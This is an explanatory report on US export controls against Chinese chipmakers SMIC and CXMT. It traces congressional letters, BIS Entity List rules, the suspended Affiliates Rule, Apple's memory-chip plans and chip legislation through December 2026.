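| 7. Pursue criminal charges against SMIC and Huawei executives | In November 2024, McCaul was still calling for possible prosecutions over SMIC |

Estevez could not have met all of these demands himself, because the Treasury imposes blocking sanctions and the Justice Department brings criminal charges. The demands on licensing and the Entity List were closest to his job.

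In October, McCaul and Mike Gallagher, Moolenaar's predecessor, bypassed Estevez and wrote to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. They called SMIC a "case study" in BIS's compromises, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Call for Swift Update to China Chip Controls*. They said BIS had loosened controls on some chipmaking tools for SMIC in 2015, then added it to the Entity List in 2020 with rules full of loopholes. They again asked for blocking sanctions on SMIC and Huawei.

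They also asked whether any member of the End-User Review Committee had formally raised concerns about SMIC's licensing policy. An answer would have helped show whether Commerce alone was responsible for the weak terms. The White House and BIS did not respond to Export Compliance Daily's requests for comment.

### Inspections and the wafer bridge

McCaul wrote to Estevez about SMIC again on 4 November 2024 and released the letter the next day. In it, McCaul (2024) dated the Mate 60 Pro's launch to "August 29" without giving the year, which makes the phone sound new, though it was 14 months old. His newer evidence came from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which had reported on SMIC's factories that October. He also cited industry experts who thought SMIC might soon make more than a million of Huawei's Ascend AI processors.

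McCaul's main concern was that BIS restricted some SMIC plants more than others. He said that SMIC South, the company's most advanced production line, faced a presumption of denial for export licenses, while the rest of the group faced few or no restrictions. SMIC South's Entity List entry did not yet contain that policy, so he was probably referring to the separate 2022 controls on plants that make advanced chips.

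SemiAnalysis had found that a "wafer bridge" connected SMIC South to a less restricted plant, making it easy to move wafers between the two buildings. A supplier could therefore get a licence to send a machine to the less restricted plant, and SMIC could use it to make advanced chips by carrying wafers across the bridge, without moving the machine out of the building named on the licence.

McCaul overstated the case when he called SMIC South's progress a "smoking gun" for a violation. He also thought BIS had probably approved enough licences for SMIC to stockpile what it needed, and buying goods under a licence is legal. SMIC would have committed a violation if it used the goods at a plant or for a purpose that the licence did not allow. Inspections could help to settle whether it did, and McCaul asked BIS to begin them immediately at every SMIC plant in China.

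BIS would have needed Chinese cooperation and enough staff. Rubio and McCaul complained in 2022 that BIS had only two export control officers in China. McCaul proposed that if China refused a full audit of SMIC's plants and books, BIS should pause all existing SMIC licences until the administration could certify to Congress that nobody was diverting the goods.

Commerce said it would respond through "appropriate channels", according to AJOT, a transport trade publication. A week earlier, it had answered similar criticism by saying that no Commerce Department had been tougher on China. The Chinese embassy accused "certain U.S. politicians" of stretching the concept of national security too far.

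### The December 2024 rule

Four weeks after McCaul's letter, BIS rewrote the entries for SMIC and all ten companies it had listed in 2020, and added a research company. The letter probably did not cause this, because McCaul himself mentioned that the administration was already considering new chip rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) set these terms:

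| Company | Footnote 5 | Licence policy |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC, the parent company | Yes | Presumption of denial, but case-by-case review of items for making 200 mm wafers at a 200 mm plant |
| SMIC Beijing, SMIC South and SMIC Northern | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| SMIC Advanced Technology R&D (Shanghai), newly listed | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| SMIC's Shanghai, Shenzhen and Tianjin companies, SMIC Holdings, SMIC Hong Kong, SJ Semiconductor and Ningbo Semiconductor | No | Presumption of denial, with case-by-case review in certain circumstances under the chipmaking rules |

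McCaul now had much of what he had asked for in 2020. The "uniquely required" test was gone, and the presumption of denial no longer depended on a nanometre threshold. The remaining exception for 200 mm wafers mainly helps older plants, because the most advanced ones use larger wafers.

Footnote 5 was also similar to the foreign direct product rule McCaul had asked for. But he had wanted to stop SMIC from getting equipment "from any location in the world", and the new rule exempted 33 countries, including Japan and most of the European Union. The Dutch government therefore still made the decisions on many of the Dutch machines that had worried him in 2021.

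The delay also reduced the rule's effect. CSIS found that Chinese chipmakers had built up a huge stockpile of equipment between October 2022 and December 2024. BIS could restrict spare parts and future purchases, but it could not take back machines SMIC already owned.

Moolenaar wrote to Raimondo two days after BIS announced the rule. He objected to setting terms plant by plant and saw no security reason for the exceptions. He also complained that BIS had left out CXMT and that the rule still let US companies ship advanced technology where a bridge or tunnel joined a restricted plant to an unlisted one. Bloomberg reported that his Democratic counterpart on the China committee, Raja Krishnamoorthi, was satisfied with the rule and expected it to hurt China's production of advanced chips.

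McCaul had raised the wafer bridge a month before Moolenaar did, and the new rule only partly dealt with it. The terms for SMIC's listed plants were now more alike, so a supplier was less likely to get a licence for one plant when BIS would refuse it for the plant next door. But the problem remained where the neighbouring plant belonged to an unlisted company. BIS also gave exporters new warning signs, such as an order for advanced equipment from a factory that makes only older chips. That sign is less useful for machines that suit both kinds of chip, the kind of machine McCaul had worried about from the start.

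### The Affiliates Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), under the Trump administration, addressed affiliates more broadly when it published the 50 percent Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025. The rule counts both direct and indirect ownership and combines the shares of all listed owners, according to the bureau's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025).

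Suppose SMIC owns 30 percent of a new chip factory, SMIC Beijing owns 25 percent, and a city investment fund that is not on the Entity List owns the other 45 percent. The rule covers the factory because the two SMIC companies together own 55 percent, even though neither has a majority. The factory also takes on the strictest terms among its listed owners, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. It could not use the parent company's exception for 200 mm wafers, because SMIC Beijing's entry doesn't have one. If SMIC Beijing sold 10 percent of the factory to the city fund, the listed companies' combined share would fall to 45 percent and the rule would no longer apply.

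The rule came very close to McCaul's 2023 demand that BIS list all of SMIC's and Huawei's subsidiaries. BIS would not have to find and name each subsidiary, as it had done with SMIC's Shanghai research company four years after listing the parent. The rule would still not cover companies in which SMIC had a large minority stake, even if SMIC controlled them in practice.

The rule had been in force for about six weeks when BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, by Egan, Fisch and colleagues at the law firm Skadden (2025), describes the suspension as part of a trade deal with China. BIS did not mention the deal in its notice and said it would keep studying the security risks from unlisted affiliates. It estimated that the suspension would save exporters 245 licence applications.

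The Bureau of Industry and Security filed a notice on 5 November 2026 with the two-month extension to January 2027, which gave the truce more time, as DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reported. China's commerce ministry then extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American companies and organisations by two months, citing the latest trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

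The United States therefore gets something in return for suspending the rule, but the exchange is hard to reconcile with McCaul and Rubio's 2020 position that commercial considerations must not outweigh national security. If BIS does not extend the suspension again, the restrictions on majority-owned affiliates will return in January 2027.

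## McCaul's 2023 request to list CXMT

On 21 May 2023, China barred operators of its critical information infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron, citing national security risks but giving no details. Two days later Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who then chaired the House's China committee, said the Commerce Department should "immediately" put CXMT on the Entity List, according to the Taipei Times. He was the first lawmaker to call for retaliation, and McCaul joined him nine days later.

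CXMT was an obvious target because it was the Chinese company most likely to gain if Micron lost the Chinese market. But analysts thought its chips were two to three generations behind Micron's, so Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea were better placed to take many of the sales.

### The letter of June 2023

McCaul and Gallagher devoted most of their letter of 1 June to those sales. They wanted Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to work with Japan and South Korea to keep Japanese and South Korean companies from replacing Micron in China, although a South Korean vice-minister had already said his government would not intervene. They also asked whether Commerce could use the Anti-Boycott Act of 2018 to stop companies from supporting the ban. The letter, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023), contains one paragraph and one question about CXMT.

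In that paragraph, McCaul and Gallagher said that CXMT's products were "widely understood to serve military and surveillance end uses" and that the company invested alongside the Chinese government and entities with military ties. Their only source for both claims was *Project 506*, a December 2022 report by the consultancy Horizon Advisory. They did not name a military customer, a weapon or a surveillance system that used CXMT's chips.

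The claim about end uses was still closer to the legal test than McCaul's 2021 case against YMTC. If BIS could show that CXMT knowingly supplied the armed forces, it would have grounds like those it gave for listing SMIC. The co-investment argument was weaker, since a company can share an investor with a military supplier without doing military work.

McCaul and Gallagher wrote that BIS had a "strong legal basis" for listing CXMT. They also asked Raimondo whether the Horizon Advisory report was sufficient evidence and, if not, which specific facts she would need. The question suggests they were less sure of the evidence than they sounded, but it was sensible. If Raimondo said yes, she would have to explain why CXMT was not on the list, and if she said no, they would know what evidence to look for. They wanted a reply by 15 June, but Commerce does not appear to have published one.

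They also asked for footnote 4, which BIS had left off YMTC's entry six months earlier, but didn't explain why CXMT deserved harsher terms than YMTC. The letter doesn't mention AI or high-bandwidth memory, although CXMT's work on high-bandwidth memory would later have been a good argument for treating it like the AI chip companies that had the footnote.

### Retaliation and the legal test

McCaul and Gallagher asked for CXMT to be listed because they thought it was a security risk and wanted to penalise China for the Micron ban. They warned that "failure to impose a cost" would invite more of the same behaviour.

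Retaliation alone would not satisfy the test for a listing. The test covers US foreign policy interests, and resisting economic coercion is arguably one of them. But BIS also needs specific facts about what the company has done or may do, and the Chinese authorities made the decision to restrict Micron. CXMT stood to profit from that decision, but BIS would have needed evidence that CXMT took part in it, for example by helping to bring the ban about, and McCaul and Gallagher offered none.

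The Micron ban could, however, give BIS a reason to act sooner against a company it already had grounds to list. This seems to be what McCaul and Gallagher meant, because they based their legal claim only on military uses, surveillance and investments. Their framing still carried a risk, because if BIS had listed CXMT that summer, the company could have argued in court that the security case was a pretext. BIS would have had a good answer if its evidence was strong, since the court would be reviewing the agency's reasons rather than the congressmen's.

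### How CXMT stayed off the list

By March 2024, BIS was considering listing CXMT and five other Chinese companies, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *US Mulls Blacklisting CXMT to Further Curb China’s Chip Advance* (2024). McCaul told Bloomberg that week that Commerce was weighing sanctions on several firms in response to the chip breakthrough in Huawei's 2023 phone. He did not mention CXMT, Micron or his own letter.

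CXMT told Bloomberg that it complied with US export rules and that its chips went into "everyday consumer products". Bloomberg noted that Micron had funded an advocacy group that had long pushed for restrictions on CXMT. Micron's commercial interest is a good reason for officials to check the evidence themselves, though it does not make the security concerns false.

In December 2024, BIS added more than 140 companies to the Entity List and restricted high-bandwidth memory, but it left CXMT off the list. The reason is unclear, though an oversight is very unlikely because BIS had been considering listing CXMT nine months earlier.

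The Pentagon acted first, putting CXMT on the Section 1260H list in January 2025. Accounts differ on whether CXMT then stayed on the list continuously. Evertiq reports that the Pentagon kept it there after a review in June 2026, while DIGITIMES's *YMTC, CXMT relisting shows US-China tech controls are moving beyond chips* (2026) describes CXMT as having "returned".

On 12 May 2025, Senators James Risch, Chuck Schumer, Mike Crapo and Elizabeth Warren asked the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to add CXMT to the Entity List and apply a foreign direct product rule to it. In their letter, they called the omission "increasingly untenable" (Chuck Schumer's office, 2025).

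BIS had drafted a list of additions that included CXMT and subsidiaries of SMIC and YMTC, according to five people cited in a Financial Times report that Tom's Hardware covered in *Trump administration could add CXMT and other Chinese chipmakers*. But the US and China had just agreed in Geneva to suspend some tariffs for 90 days, and officials argued that new listings could upset the talks. This is the clearest reported reason for any of the delays, and it is unrelated to the evidence against CXMT. The later suspension of the Affiliates Rule suggests that trade talks continued to restrain BIS.

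### The memory shortage and Apple

In 2026 the question became more urgent because DRAM was scarce. Prices rose by more than 50 percent in one quarter and had roughly quadrupled since the previous autumn, according to *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (Akhter, 2026). Dell and HP were evaluating CXMT's memory, and Apple was testing chips from both CXMT and YMTC for devices sold in China, as it had done with YMTC's in 2022.

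Akhter reports that Apple asked the US government for assurances that it would not impose sanctions cutting off supplies from CXMT. A listing could make it harder for CXMT to get the tools and spare parts it needs, so the possibility of one was a business risk for Apple.

Existing rules already required American companies to get a licence to share product information with CXMT or YMTC, though not to buy standard chips, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in iClarified's *Commerce Secretary Opposes Apple's Chinese Memory Chip Plan* (2026). For CXMT, this requirement presumably came from the separate controls on factories that make advanced chips. But Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, said memory did not involve much customisation, so Apple might not need to share much information.

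Members of Congress objected in two letters that July:

- **To Lutnick.** John Moolenaar and George Whitesides asked BIS to speed up a formal review to add CXMT to the Entity List and to tighten YMTC's entry. They also wanted to stop American companies from using either firm's memory in AI systems, data centres and critical infrastructure, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026).
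- **To Apple.** Seven senators from both parties asked Tim Cook to promise not to use CXMT or YMTC memory in any product. They did not believe that Apple would confine the chips to China, because once a part had passed its tests, selling it worldwide would take only one more purchasing decision. The letter comes from Chuck Schumer's office (2026).

McCaul signed neither letter, and he does not appear to have commented publicly on Apple's 2026 plan. His well-known criticism of Apple in 2022 was about YMTC.

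The senators also reminded Apple of Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023. From December 2027, it bars federal agencies from acquiring products that use chips from CXMT, YMTC or SMIC. Apple could still sell a phone with a CXMT chip to a private customer.

In August, Lutnick sided with the critics of Apple's plan, which Micron had urged the White House to block. "The Trump administration is not in favor of that," he said, adding that he had told Apple so "plainly". His statement put pressure on Apple but did not add CXMT to the Entity List.

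### CXMT's lawsuit and Cotton's letter

CXMT sued the Pentagon in a Washington federal court on 28 August 2026 to get off the Section 1260H list. It argues that its chips follow a standard civilian specification and are not defence hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting*. This only partly answers McCaul and Gallagher's claim, because an army can use standard memory too. But it means the type of chip proves little, so the government needs evidence about CXMT's customers or its ties to the military.

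In *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026), Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer in Shanghai, said CXMT's lawsuit against the Pentagon would test whether broad ties to China's industry ministry or state-asset regulator are enough to call a company military-linked. He also cited recent rulings involving the drone maker DJI and other Chinese companies as signs that judges will examine the government's evidence. A win for CXMT would not prevent an Entity List entry, but it would weaken a request that relies on the Pentagon's designation, as Moolenaar and Whitesides's partly did.

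On 12 November, Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged Lutnick to bar CXMT from the US market and deny it American technology. He called the company "a growing risk" to American prosperity and military superiority, according to Reuters' *Republican senator urges ban on Chinese chipmaker CXMT from US market* (2026). His request to deny CXMT American technology suggests that the company was still not on the Entity List.

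### The arguments over a listing

The case for listing CXMT has changed since McCaul and Gallagher made it. The four senators who wrote to Lutnick in 2025 were mainly worried about high-bandwidth memory for AI. They cited estimates that CXMT was only three years behind the world's leaders and planned to produce HBM3, a generation of this memory, by early 2026. Their argument is more specific than the one in the 2023 letter because it identifies a product and explains how it could help China's armed forces. It depends on a future risk, which the legal test allows.

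Supporters also object to state subsidies. The seven senators wrote that state shareholders held more than 35 percent of CXMT before its planned Shanghai share listing, and that state capital had kept it operating through years of heavy losses. They feared that cheap Chinese memory would drive Western producers out of business, as had happened in other industries. But they acknowledged that CXMT was charging more than its competitors in some cases and had recently raised its prices. So CXMT was not generally undercutting its rivals in 2026, although it might when the shortage ends.

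Akhter, a Microsoft lawyer writing in a personal capacity, is more concerned about dependence. He argues that Apple's approval would help turn CXMT into a global competitor and give Beijing more leverage over American companies, even if every chip stayed in China. He wants Commerce to list CXMT and refuse Apple the assurances it sought.

Apple's position reflects the main practical argument against restrictions, which is that they could worsen the memory shortage. CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, so if a listing cut its production, buyers everywhere would compete for fewer chips. Khan said Apple "has to look at all options" during the shortage, including more output from its existing US suppliers. The seven senators pointed to new US memory plants, but those still under construction could not relieve the shortage immediately.

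Listing CXMT could also harm trade talks, a concern officials raised in 2025. If China retaliated against American companies or ended the truce, the United States could lose more than it gained from restricting one chipmaker. McCaul has long held that commercial interests should not outweigh national security, but the truce also involves foreign policy, which BIS can legitimately consider.

A listing could also push CXMT towards Chinese toolmakers, as seems to have happened with YMTC. That would support Representative Brad Sherman's complaint that China finds other sources, though supporters of a listing can reply that China was pursuing self-sufficiency anyway. YMTC's experience suggests that a listing would slow CXMT for a time but not stop it.

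### McCaul's bill and the MATCH Act

In April 2026, McCaul was working on legislation that would change the export control system, not on a new request to list CXMT. He introduced H.R. 8284, McCaul's *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026), on 15 April. The text makes three main changes:

- BIS could no longer rely indefinitely on its private notices to individual companies. A notice would lapse 60 days after BIS issued a licence under it unless the government published its terms.
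- Commerce would have 90 days to publish the standards that officials should use when they apply a presumption of denial.
- National security experts, industry specialists and academics would each hold a third of the seats on BIS's technical advisory committees.

Rep. Michael McCaul's office said the bill would "enforce" a presumption of denial for sensitive technology. The text as introduced is weaker. It would require officials to explain how they apply that policy but would not extend it to any new product or company. It names no Chinese chipmaker and would not put CXMT on the Entity List.

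The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of McCaul's bill by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). At the same meeting, it unanimously approved H.R. 8169, Representative Ann Wagner's bill to speed up decisions on Entity List proposals. Wagner's bill deals more directly than McCaul's with delays like the one in CXMT's case. In June, McCaul proposed in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) that his bill's provisions be added to a larger House bill.

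The MATCH Act, which McCaul supported but did not write, would affect CXMT much more. As introduced, it covered every factory of five named companies, according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from the sponsor's office. The committee then worked from a substitute, Baumgartner's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which replaced the names with general criteria and a reference to Section 5949. The table compares the two versions.

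| Company | Bill as introduced | Committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC | All factories | All factories, through Section 5949 |
| YMTC | All factories | All factories, through Section 5949 |
| CXMT | All factories | Probably all factories, through Section 5949, if certain US controls already applied to it on 1 January 2026 |
| Hua Hong | All factories | Factories that make advanced chips |
| Huawei | All factories | Factories that make advanced chips |

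The substitute probably covers CXMT without an Entity List entry because it also counts controls on what a factory makes. It exempts existing factories in China whose owners are based outside the country, which would protect Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories there.

If an ally did not adopt matching controls in time, the substitute would require Commerce to restrict that country's most important chipmaking machines and block its sales to the covered factories, even if the machines had very little American content. Engineers would also need a licence to service equipment in the covered factories. CXMT would face many of the restrictions that McCaul and Gallagher wanted in 2023, and some that they had not requested. BIS would not need to show that CXMT met the Entity List's legal test, because Congress would have made the decision.

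McCaul told the committee that the first Trump administration had secured a signed agreement with the Dutch and Japanese governments, and that President Biden had then relied on trust. He did not mention CXMT. He said the bill gave allies 150 days to agree, but the substitute allows 240. The committee adopted a further change by voice vote, which may explain the difference.

The committee approved the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8. Three days later, China's commerce ministry objected that the committee's export control bills would destabilise semiconductor supply chains (MLex, *China opposes US MATCH Act, warns of global trade disruption, countermeasures*, 2026). By July, supporters were trying to attach the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

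Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to that plan on 3 December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval supporters needed. Negotiators had softened the servicing rules so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China, instead of facing an outright ban. McCaul's H.R. 8284 is not one of the three bills in the agreement. Neither it nor the MATCH Act had become law by 4 December, when Congress had not yet released the defence bill's final text.
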